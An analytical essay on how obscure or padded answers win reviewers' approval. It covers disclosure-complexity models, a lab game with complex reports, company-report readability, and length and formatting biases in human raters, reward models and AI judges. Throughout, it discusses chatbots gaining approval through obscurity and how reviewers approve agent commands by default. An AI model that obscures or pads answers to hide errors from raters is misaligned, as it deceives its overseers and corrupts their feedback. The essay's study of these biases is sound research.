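Suppose a rater sees a clear answer and an obscure answer to the same question, each correct independently of the other, and picks whichever seems likelier to be correct. When 80% of answers are correct, the obscure one seems 73% likely to be correct if it makes a bad impression and 86% if it makes a good one. For the clear one, the figures are 31% and 97%. The rater therefore picks the obscure answer only if the clear one makes a bad impression, which happens 26% of the time. The same condition applies when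 40% of answers are correct, but the clear one then makes a bad impression 58% of the time.

The pattern reverses when a reviewer compares answers. Obscurity then helps when most answers are wrong, because the reviewer can usually see that a clear wrong answer is wrong and picks the obscure one by default. If raters behave at all like this, training on comparisons would reward obscurity mainly on hard questions, where the model is usually wrong.

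With graded scores, obscurity no longer helps right answers. If the rater reports how likely each answer is to be correct, the average score in the 80% case is 80%, whether the answers are clear or obscure. But obscurity raises the average score of wrong answers from 37% to 78% and lowers that of right answers from 91% to 81%. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (2023) describes a related model of company reports, in which share prices react less to a complex, uninformative report because only some sophisticated investors respond to it, and even they may fail to see through it.

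### How common is approval by default?

Programmers often approve AI agents' requests by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests to run a command. They looked harder at the agent's plans, rejecting 39%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were careless. But in a related experiment, the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could a sensible belief that the next request would be safe after dozens of safe ones.

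The company ran this study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The study also concerns short commands, which a reviewer who isn't reading will approve even if they are clear. So it shows that approval by default can be common, but not that complexity makes the problem worse.

More reliable AI may make approval by default more common. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that human overseers have less reason to make an effort as the AI becomes more accurate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly find that keeping reviewers vigilant costs more when errors are rare, a result described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If a chatbot improved from 40% to 80% correct, obscurity that had failed before would thus start to work, though the chatbot would also have fewer mistakes to hide.

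The cost of checking can have the same effect even if checking always reveals the truth. In Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, readers decide whether to ignore a paper, verify it or trust it unread. A correct result is worth V to them, a wrong one costs them D, and verification costs c. If ρ is the author's chance of being right, readers verify when

c/V ≤ ρ < 1 − c/D.

Readers who can verify check authors whose accuracy falls within a middle range, ignore those below it and trust those above it. If V is 3 and D is 7, readers who can't verify have the same 70% threshold as the rater above. When the effort of checking is 1, readers who can verify check authors who are right between 33% and 86% of the time. When it is 2, the range shrinks to between 67% and 71%, so they now trust an author who is right 80% of the time and ignore one who is right 40% of the time, instead of checking them.

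### Do the assumptions fit raters?

Both main models assume that reviewers are rational and know how often to expect a good product, but raters may not know this. Suppose the rater in the worked example believes that 80% of answers are correct when only 40% are. If the answers are clear, the mistake does no harm, because the rater still approves only the 42 that make a good impression, 6 of which are wrong. If the answers are obscure, the rater approves all 100, including 60 wrong ones. A well-informed rater would have rejected all the obscure answers, so overconfidence in a chatbot can lead raters to approve by default what they should have rejected.

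*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how overconfidence affects an AI reviewer that checks AI-written briefs against company filings. When given the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose, but tended to switch abruptly between checking nearly everything and nearly nothing. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This is roughly how a rational reviewer with a false belief would behave, but the experiment used a single model with costs spelled out in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in which people made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports.

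In Lijo's model, even a perfectly rational reviewer can miss errors. In his example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. The best policy is to keep checking until only 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts still contain an error. If errors took twice as long to find, that figure would double to 1.7%. For drafts that start with a 10% error rate, the reviewer would then spend about 18 minutes checking instead of 12, and still miss twice as many errors. For drafts with a 1% error rate, the reviewer wouldn't check at all.

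Another assumption is that reviewers can see how complex a report is. This holds better for length than for a missing step in a proof. Malenko points out that visible complexity lets honest senders stand out, because senders of bad products have more to lose from being transparent. Perez-Richet and Prady's model suggests why this may not work. If reviewers took clarity as proof of quality, they would approve clear reports without reading them, and senders of bad products would start writing clearly too.

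Perez-Richet and Prady find that good and bad senders may behave differently when reviewers can't see complexity at all. If the reviewer has a validation bias, bad senders always write above their natural level of complexity. Good senders have incentives in both directions, and they simplify under the bell-curve condition given earlier. Hidden complexity is therefore a better sign of a bad answer than visible complexity, but raters can't use it because they can't see it.

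The models also assume that the sender knows whether the product is good, but a language model has only partial information about whether its answer is right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared the average probabilities that models assigned to the words of their right and wrong answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's internal activity held more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence did. But when the model changed its answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time.

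However, the basic result doesn't require the sender to know whether the product is good. Malenko works through a simple version in which the sender doesn't know and just wants approval. If the reviewer would accept the product anyway, the sender still chooses maximum complexity. If the reviewer wouldn't accept it anyway, and the product is more likely good than bad, the sender is as transparent as possible.

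If the product is more likely to be bad than good, the sender makes it as complex as possible while a good impression is still enough for approval. In the 40% case above, the sender lowers the accuracy of the rater's impressions from 90% to about 78%, which raises overall approval from 42% to 44%. Approval of right answers falls from 90% to 78%, while approval of wrong ones rises from 10% to 22%.

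Perez-Richet and Prady's model rules out extra complexity when the reviewer rejects by default, because they assume that senders settle on what suits good products. Training that rewards every approved answer equally doesn't favour right answers in this way, so it could encourage a little obscurity even if raters also reject by default.

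## Do people see through deliberate complexity?

When a reviewer can only accept or reject, even a sender with good news can gain by being unclear. But if the reviewer estimates a value instead, a sender with the best possible news can only lose by hiding it. People who realise this should treat a needlessly complicated report as bad news, even if they can't follow it. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do this in a laboratory game where senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports.

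In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer produced that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could send a single "3" or a table of 20 numbers that added up to 3. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and everyone knew this.

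If receivers are suspicious enough, complexity should almost disappear. A sender with a 10 has nothing to hide and reports it plainly. Receivers can then infer that a long report hides a 9 at most, which gives a sender with a 9 a reason to be plain too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a sender with a 1 might still send a long report.

The 294 participants played 30 rounds with changing partners, and the sender was chosen at random each time. After every round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess, so they had many chances to learn.

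### What the players did

Senders still made many reports complex, using more than five numbers in 57% of them and at least 15 in 38%. They mostly did so when they had something to hide.

| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more numbers | Average guess, all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 14% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.6 |

Guesses were off by an average of 0.2 for reports of up to five numbers and 1.1 for reports of 15 or more. For the longest reports, the secret number averaged 3.5 and the guess averaged 4.1. Part of this gap arose because the computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time. Without those rounds, guesses about the longest reports were still almost half a point too high.

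The median guess was correct for every secret number. Complexity therefore worked by causing some large mistakes, while many receivers did the sum correctly. These mistakes were enough to make long reports profitable for senders with low or middling numbers. With practice, receivers' average error on long reports fell slightly, from 1.3 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten. But senders whose secret number was 1 also learned to send longer reports.

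### Naive or overconfident?

Receivers might guess too high because they don't realise that long reports tend to hide low numbers, or because they do realise it but trust their own arithmetic too much.

After the game, Jin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The true average was 3.6, and the participants' average estimate was 2.5, so they were too suspicious. Yet their guesses about such reports during the game had averaged 4.2. Only 12.6% of participants were naive, which Jin and colleagues defined as giving an estimate above the true average.

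Overconfidence was more common. Of the 160 participants who also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers, 33.8% overestimated how many they got right.

Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. The secret number was 7 in only about 5% of the reports with 15 or more numbers, and it was 1, 2 or 3 in more than half of them. On the test, participants who finished a sum in time got it right about 73% of the time. At these rates, if a wrong total is equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers, a total of 7 is right only about 56% of the time, and when it is wrong, the secret number is usually lower. A careful receiver would take this into account, but one who feels sure of the sum will guess 7.

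Jin and colleagues then built a model of receivers who make arithmetic mistakes but know how often they make them and which secret numbers tend to come with long reports. The model predicted that guesses would be 0.18 too low when the secret number was in the middle of the scale, but the real guesses were 0.10 too high. Making 12.6% of the simulated receivers naive hardly changed the prediction. Adding the overconfidence seen in the test moved the prediction to 0.02 too high and made the model fit the guesses much better overall.

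In the 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues wrote that receivers understood why senders used complexity, and blamed overconfidence for the mistakes. In the published abstract, they say only that naivety or overconfidence could explain them. The more cautious wording seems justified, because participants gave their estimates after the game and earned nothing for accuracy, so they may have had different beliefs while playing. Jin and colleagues also report in the draft that a model in which every receiver is completely naive predicts the guesses well. Still, the average estimate suggests that most participants understood the senders' motive, and that understanding it didn't fully protect them.

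Some of the overestimation would have happened without a sender. Nobody can guess below 1, so mistakes about a 1 can only be too high. In an extra test, 70 participants added up similar tables after the researchers told them how likely each total was. They overestimated the 1s by an average of 0.95, compared with 1.33 in the game. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

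### Vague messages and a rule against them

A message can also mislead people who have no trouble understanding it. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studied vague messages in a similar game with numbers from 0 to 5. The 158 participants in Munich kept the same role for 15 rounds. In one version, senders could name any range that included their number or stay silent. In the other, they had to give the exact number or stay silent.

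A sender with a 2 does best to say "between 2 and 5". A suspicious receiver guesses 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive receiver picks the middle of the range, 3.5. Most senders understood this, and receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range, as the theory predicts. Deversi and colleagues classified 43% of receivers as naive, but to be counted as naive, a receiver only had to guess the middle in 15% of the rounds in which the sender hadn't given an exact number.

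Requiring exact numbers had mixed results. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague, but 52% of the time when they had to be precise. Silence misled naive receivers, who tended to assume that a silent sender had an average number. Overall, receivers' mistakes shrank by 0.06 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Naive receivers' mistakes shrank by 0.25 points, while other receivers' mistakes grew by 0.14 points, though that increase could have been due to chance.

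The researchers attribute the weak overall result to a few senders who made odd choices, such as staying silent with a 5. In the 70% of rounds where senders behaved as the theory predicts, precision reduced mistakes by a statistically significant 0.16 points. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the data, so the benefit to naive receivers is more convincing.

### Do hard-to-read company reports hide bad news?

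In Jin and colleagues' game, a single number could always convey the whole truth, so any complexity was unnecessary. A company's motives for writing a long report are harder to judge, since its business may actually be complicated.

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, found that US companies with lower earnings filed longer and less readable annual reports. Li measured readability with the Fog index, a rough estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs:

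Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A report with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18, which the index classes as unreadable.

In an earlier draft covering 55,719 annual reports, Li describes the relationship between readability and current earnings as statistically significant but small. This makes sense, since complicated prose can't do much to hide earnings that the same report sets out in tables. Readability was more strongly related to later earnings, with profits less likely to last at companies whose reports were hard to read. Managers may have been hiding that a good year was a one-off, but a one-off profit may also take more explaining than a routine one.

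Loughran and McDonald (2014) argue in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that the Fog index suits business writing badly, because the long words it counts are mostly familiar ones such as "company", "operations" and "management". They prefer to gauge readability by the report's file size. After a company filed a larger report, its share price tended to be more volatile and analysts disagreed more about its earnings.

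Aghamolla and Smith (2022) list research on both sides of the dispute in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, and cite Loughran and McDonald's paper as evidence that managers add complexity to convey detail. However, Loughran and McDonald treat length as a burden on readers and want companies to write more concisely. Better support for the view that complexity conveys detail comes from Siano and Wysocki, who found that the amount of numbers in a text largely accounts for earlier findings about readability. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) also found that precise technical language helps experts exchange information on earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors and analysts. Complexity can also have an innocent cause, such as a language barrier. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu (2012) studied calls that companies outside the US held in English, and found more complex language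 where that barrier was greater.

Aghamolla and Smith offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They sorted quarterly reports by how the share price reacted to the company's results, and found the most complex writing after very good and very bad news. The differences were a fraction of a point on the Fog index. In their model, managers with very good news provide technical detail that expert investors can appreciate. Managers with very bad news write something equally complicated but less informative, and non-expert investors can't tell the difference.

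### Splitting complexity into two parts

In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) used earnings calls to try to separate informative complexity from obfuscation. The analysts who question managers on these calls have little reason to obfuscate, so their language can serve as a benchmark for how complicated a discussion of the company needs to be.

1. Calculate the Fog index separately for the managers' prepared presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions.
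2. Across all the calls, fit a regression that predicts the managers' Fog from the analysts' Fog and from signs of a complicated business, such as acquisitions, debt and research spending: Fog(managers) = β₀ + β₁ × Fog(analysts) + Σ βᵢ × (business measure i) + e.
3. Count the predicted value as information and the remainder, e, as obfuscation. If the regression predicts a Fog of 13 and a manager's answers score 15, the obfuscation part is +2.
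4. Check whether the two parts are related in opposite ways to an outcome that reflects how well informed investors are.

Finally, Bushee and colleagues looked at how easily investors could trade the company's shares, which becomes harder when some people know much more than others. Shares were harder to trade when there was more obfuscation and easier to trade when there was more information. Arnold (2018), in a summary published under the same title, reports that the study covered 60,172 calls and linked obfuscation to a fall of up to 12% in how easily shares traded. Even companies that were doing badly used complexity partly to inform.

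Bushee and Huang (2024) used the same method in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* to test whether professionals see through obfuscation. In almost 30,000 calls, more obfuscation predicted lower earnings growth the following year, while more informative complexity predicted higher growth. Analysts adjusted their forecasts in the right direction in both cases. Investors reacted promptly to obfuscation, and share prices fell, but prices took longer to rise after informative complexity, apparently because investors waited for the analysts' reports.

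This is encouraging, but the method can't show that managers intended to hide anything. Any complexity the regression doesn't predict counts as obfuscation, even if it comes from a manager's long-winded style or from an answer about a new product that the analysts know little about. The benchmark isn't fully independent either, because analysts respond to what managers tell them. Bushee and Huang assume that managers who want to inform will prompt analysts to ask more complex questions. If analysts instead pick up a manager's needless jargon, the method will count some of the obfuscation as information.

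### What would count as necessary complexity in an AI answer?

Researchers could apply the same idea to AI answers by predicting how long or difficult an answer needs to be and treating the rest as excess. They would then have to check whether the excess makes raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise the method would only find unusually long answers.

Choosing the benchmark is the hard part. The user's question is the nearest equivalent to the analysts' questions, but it is a poor guide because a short question like "Is this mole dangerous?" may need a careful answer. Analysts are also experts discussing a company they know, whereas people often ask a chatbot about things they don't understand.

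Answers by human experts would be a better benchmark, if the experts write for the same reader and are paid for accuracy, not approval. Several experts would need to answer each question, since some people are naturally wordy. Alternatively, an editor could cut the AI's answer to the shortest version that keeps every relevant claim. This would identify padding well, but the editor would have to decide what is relevant. If someone asks how much ibuprofen to take, a warning about blood thinners goes beyond the question but may be the most useful sentence in the answer.

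A third possible benchmark is the same model before developers trained it on raters' choices. Like the analysts, it had not yet been rewarded for obfuscating. But the training may also have taught it to include useful detail, so the later model's extra length could be partly obfuscation and partly useful detail.

Researchers should compare answers directly with whichever benchmark they choose. A regression's residuals always average zero, so the method can rank answers by excess length but can't show how much excess there is in total. If every chatbot wrote twice as much as necessary, the regression's predicted lengths would include that excess.

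AI researchers can easily show different raters a long and a short version of the same answer, whereas people who study company filings can't release two versions of the same annual report to compare how the market reacts. The experiment with raters would give better evidence of cause and effect than splitting up complexity after the fact. The splitting method would be more useful for old records of raters' choices, where it could pick out answers worth a second look.

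### Raters are neither players nor investors

The players in Jin and colleagues' game had several advantages over a typical rater. They knew that senders wanted high guesses, and they had been senders themselves. They knew that a single number would have been enough, so they had good reason to distrust a long report. They earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after every round. A rater may not think of a chatbot's answer as shaped by the pursuit of approval, can't assume that extra text is useless, and often doesn't learn which answers were wrong.

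Other differences could help raters, who may have more than a minute and can look things up. Reading an argument also differs from adding 20 numbers, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence matters as much for complicated language. It might matter more, because a reader can skim a long argument, find it familiar and feel that they have checked it, while someone who gets a sum wrong has at least tried to add the numbers.

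Investors have more protection because they risk their own money and can wait for other people's analysis. H. Scott Asay, W. Brooke Elliott and Kristina Rennekamp found that investors rely more on outside sources when a company's report is hard to read, which partly defeats the obfuscation, according to the publication CFO. Research by Reuven Lehavy and colleagues, described in The University Record, found that hard-to-read reports also attract more analysts, who take about two days longer to update their forecasts. Those forecasts are less accurate, so the extra effort doesn't fully make up for the difficulty.

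A market can also correct some individual mistakes, because investors who see through a report can trade against those who don't. Raters can't cancel out each other's errors this way. Suppose 13% of raters always choose the longer of two equally wrong answers because they miss its mistake, and the other 87% split evenly. The longer answer wins 56.5% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices will give it the higher score, even though most raters have no preference for length.

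## How strongly do raters, reward models and AI judges favour longer and formatted answers?

The 13% in that example is only an illustration, but researchers have measured how much people reward text that adds nothing. In the cleanest test, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*) padded some peer reviews, which are scientists' assessments of each other's papers. They asked people at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate the quality of padded and unpadded reviews.

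The researchers took ten reviews of ten different papers and lengthened each by hand, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They turned the heading of each text box into an opening sentence, repeated the summary in other boxes, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 evaluators then rated one version of one review, with access to the paper. None had previously seen the original reviews.

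The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, about half a point above the originals' 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues also found that a person who rated the padded version of a review gave it a higher score than a person who rated the original 64% of the time (margin of error 60% to 69%). Ties are split evenly, so the figure would be 50% if padding made no difference. For comparison, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than similar reviews that recommended rejecting it.

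A preference for detail can't easily explain this result, because the padding mostly repeated information the evaluators already had. The padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and scores for understanding the paper the least, by 0.25. This pattern suggests that people treat length as a sign of thoroughness. But omissions may also be harder to notice in a longer review, which would raise the coverage score. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because it didn't test whether evaluators missed more errors or omissions in padded reviews.

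The margin of error reflects differences between evaluators but not between reviews, and ten reviews are a small sample. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study, and they might have read more carefully if their ratings had mattered. Each evaluator saw only one version, whereas a rater who compares two chatbot answers side by side might notice copied text more easily.

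### Length in human ratings of chatbots

Ratings of real chatbot answers also favour length, though by very different amounts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person saw up to four models' answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than average for its prompt scored 5.6 points higher. This is modest, since the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. The median answer was only 57 words long, so the result may reflect a preference for a paragraph over a sentence, and it is weak evidence about much longer answers.

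The difference is much smaller in the data that Oprea and Bâra analysed, where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This small average difference could still reflect a strong preference for length if the two answers in each pair were about equally long. But if they typically differed by 400 characters, a gap of 16 would mean that the longer answer was chosen only about 52% of the time.

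Even careful readers can strongly prefer longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, looked up facts when necessary and wrote down their reasons, but when judging overall quality they favoured the longer answer 68% of the time, counting a tie as half. If length were only a shortcut for hurried raters, it should have mattered less here, although the study had no hurried raters for comparison.

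The figure ranged from 58% in Norwegian to 87% in Hindi. Differences between the models that wrote the answers may explain part of that range. In Hindi, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote by far the longest answers, so annotators may have preferred them for their Hindi rather than their length.

### Reward models that reward length and reward models that punish it

A reward model's preferences can differ from those of the raters it learned from. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on the school mathematics problems described earlier. An unbiased model would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or long.

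| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Correlation between score and length, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The older model picks the short correct solution about half the time, which is chance level, so it apparently can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems. It picks the long correct solution 84% of the time, most likely because it is long. A test whose correct answers happened to be longer would therefore make this model look competent.

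The four newer models do the reverse and favour shorter solutions. AllenAI's model scores the correct solution above the wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one is short, but only 56% when it is long. The developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. A mild preference for brevity would be reasonable between two correct solutions, but here it leads the models to score some wrong solutions above correct ones.

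A small language model wrote the long versions by elaborating on the short ones, and it may have introduced mistakes that caused part of the drop in scores.

The correlations in the table's last column are a poor measure of length bias because they combine answers to different questions. They show that all five models tend to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a broader set of test questions, which seems to contradict the rest of the table. But if some questions call for long answers and also tend to get good ones, length and score will rise together even in a model with no length bias. When the models instead scored 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10, ignoring its direction. The effect of a reward model's length bias on training depends on the bias's direction, which now differs between models.

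### AI judges compared with people

Early AI judges favoured length more than people did. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose the more helpful of two conversations that people had already compared. The people tended to prefer longer answers themselves. When they did, the AI judges usually agreed with them, but when people chose the shorter answer, the judges often still chose the longer one. Saito and colleagues measured this as

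bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer).

A judge whose disagreements had nothing to do with length would score zero. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

Mikhailov and colleagues made a similar comparison with twelve newer judges. On average, across seven languages and five criteria such as relevance and truthfulness, the judges favoured the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people did so 60.2% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points more often each judge favoured the longer answer than people did on the same pairs.

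| AI judge | All languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +6.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.8 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | +5.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | +0.7 |

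The three small models at the bottom often failed to give a usable verdict, so their figures are less reliable. For overall quality, the average gap between AI judges and people was almost zero when the two answers were similar in length, but 9 points when one was at least twice as long.

The AI judges also tended to rate longer answers as more truthful. When annotators rated two answers equally truthful and a judge didn't, the judge favoured the longer one 69% of the time. Length may make claims more convincing to the judges, but the annotators may also have missed real differences.

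Comparing judges with people can make even a perfect judge look biased towards longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 140 of 200 pairs, and people pick the better answer three quarters of the time, whichever one is longer. They choose the longer answer in 120 pairs, 15 of them wrongly, and the shorter answer in 80 pairs, 35 of them wrongly. A judge that was always right would disagree with 44% of their choices of the shorter answer but only 12.5% of their choices of the longer one. It would score 0.31 on Saito and colleagues' measure, almost the same as GPT-4, despite having no length bias. It would also choose the longer answer 70% of the time, compared with 60% for people, a larger gap than for eleven of the twelve judges in the table.

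The gap between how often a judge and the annotators chose the longer answer was 2 to 4 points for the three real judges that agreed most with the annotators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B), and 6 to 11 points for the next six. If the judges favoured length because they judged better than people, the best judges should have had the largest gaps, so that explanation is probably wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because a judge that agrees with people more often will also tend to choose the longer answer about as often as they do.

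### Padding an answer and cutting it short

A better test changes an answer's length without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* uses two length tests. In the expansion test, a language model elaborated on 50 short answers without adding new facts, lengthening them from an average of 64 words to 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie or slightly prefer the original. The truncation test cut each of 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of its length. An unbiased judge should prefer the complete answer.

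Neither test is enough alone, because a judge that always picks the longer text would get every truncation pair right, and one that chooses at random would show no bias in the expansion test. A judge that bases its choices on content should do well on both.

The first column below is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For example, a score of +0.40 means the judge chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the shorter one in 30%. The last column is the same difference for formatted and plain versions of an answer.

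| AI judge | Longer over shorter (expansion) | Complete answer preferred (truncation) | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers even when the extra length added no facts, while GPT-4o and Claude seemed to give more weight to content. But Claude's result could well be chance, because it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one.

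Asking the judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding didn't reduce the preference for length. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40. If judges were using length as a shortcut, we might expect more deliberate reasoning to reduce the preference. Perhaps it gave them more chance to find merit in the extra detail.

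In 16 of the 50 pairs in the expansion test, the answer meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. The study counts whichever answer was longer as the long one, so its scores mix a preference for padded answers with a preference for original ones.

Claude Sonnet 4's measured length preference also depended on the method. It slightly favoured shorter answers in the expansion test, but favoured longer ones 9 points more often than people did in Mikhailov and colleagues' English pairs. The longer and shorter answers in those pairs came from different models and often said different things, so Claude may have been responding to content rather than length. The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

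### Are raters right to prefer longer answers?

People who choose longer answers may be getting more out of them. Saito and colleagues argue that a fair judge should ignore attributes such as race and gender but should consider length, because it can affect how helpful an answer is. An earlier study cited by Goldberg and colleagues found that articles with longer peer reviews later received more citations. Longer reviews may therefore often be better, even though padding a review doesn't improve it.

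Some people also seem to want longer answers for their own sake. In the ratings from late 2023, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people who asked for more detail in their written feedback gave length more weight, while those who asked for brevity gave it less. The link for brevity held even when people had asked for it in an earlier conversation. People who knowingly choose long answers because they like them aren't necessarily being misled, though they may still miss errors in them.

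Raters' ordinary choices can't show how much of their preference for longer answers is reasonable, because longer answers usually differ in content too. In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers preferred the output designed to be better in 67% of comparisons, but that output was almost always the longer one. The lawyers may have recognised good legal work or just liked long documents.

Researchers can instead measure quality separately and check whether it rises with length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for answers to clinical cases. The answers that won comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, but they tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety. This doesn't show that the extra length was worthless, because a long answer could be less safe and still explain the condition better.

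The strongest designs rewrite a single answer, but what they show depends on what the rewriting adds. Goldberg and colleagues padded answers mostly by repeating existing text, which gave evaluators little new to value but was cruder than anything a modern chatbot is likely to write. Elaboration written by a language model is more realistic, but it may make an answer easier to follow even if it adds no facts. In that case, preferring the longer answer isn't clearly a bias.

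Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing right answers with wrong ones. Extra explanation might make a correct solution more useful to a pupil and so justify a higher score, but it can hardly justify a score below that of a wrong solution. The newer reward models' lower scores for longer answers are therefore easier to call a bias than the older model's higher scores. Higher scores for length would be just as clearly a bias if researchers lengthened the wrong solution instead and it then scored above the right one.

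### Headings, lists and bold type

Formatting is easier to separate from content than length is, since a list and a paragraph can contain the same words. When *Judging the Judges* compared formatted and plain versions of the same content, four of the five AI judges strongly preferred the formatted one. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so answer order doesn't explain the preference. Claude and the Gemini models favoured formatting much more strongly than length.

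People's preference for formatted answers appears to be weaker. On the 30 pairs that two people judged, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. In the ratings from late 2023, answers with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher out of 100, about a third of the difference associated with length. But the answers also differed in content, so even this small difference may not come from the formatting.

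The AI judges' preference for formatting also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the formatted version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. The judges may be responding partly to real differences in readability, since numbered steps can help a reader follow a calculation but get in the way of a story.

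The human comparison is too small to show how much that explanation accounts for. The two people, one of whom was the study's author, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above chance. There were only about six pairs for each kind of question, too few to show whether people also want formatting for mathematics and plain prose for stories.

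## Why does training make models write longer answers?

Training a model on the judgments of raters and reward models changes how it writes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of that change is greater length. They trained small language models in three settings. WebGPT used people's comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange websites and treated the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD used conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one of them worse.

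In each setting, the researchers fitted a reward model and then trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Training increased both scores and answer length. To see how much of the score increase came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had only made answers longer, more answers would have fallen into higher-scoring bands, but scores within each band would have stayed the same.

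| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
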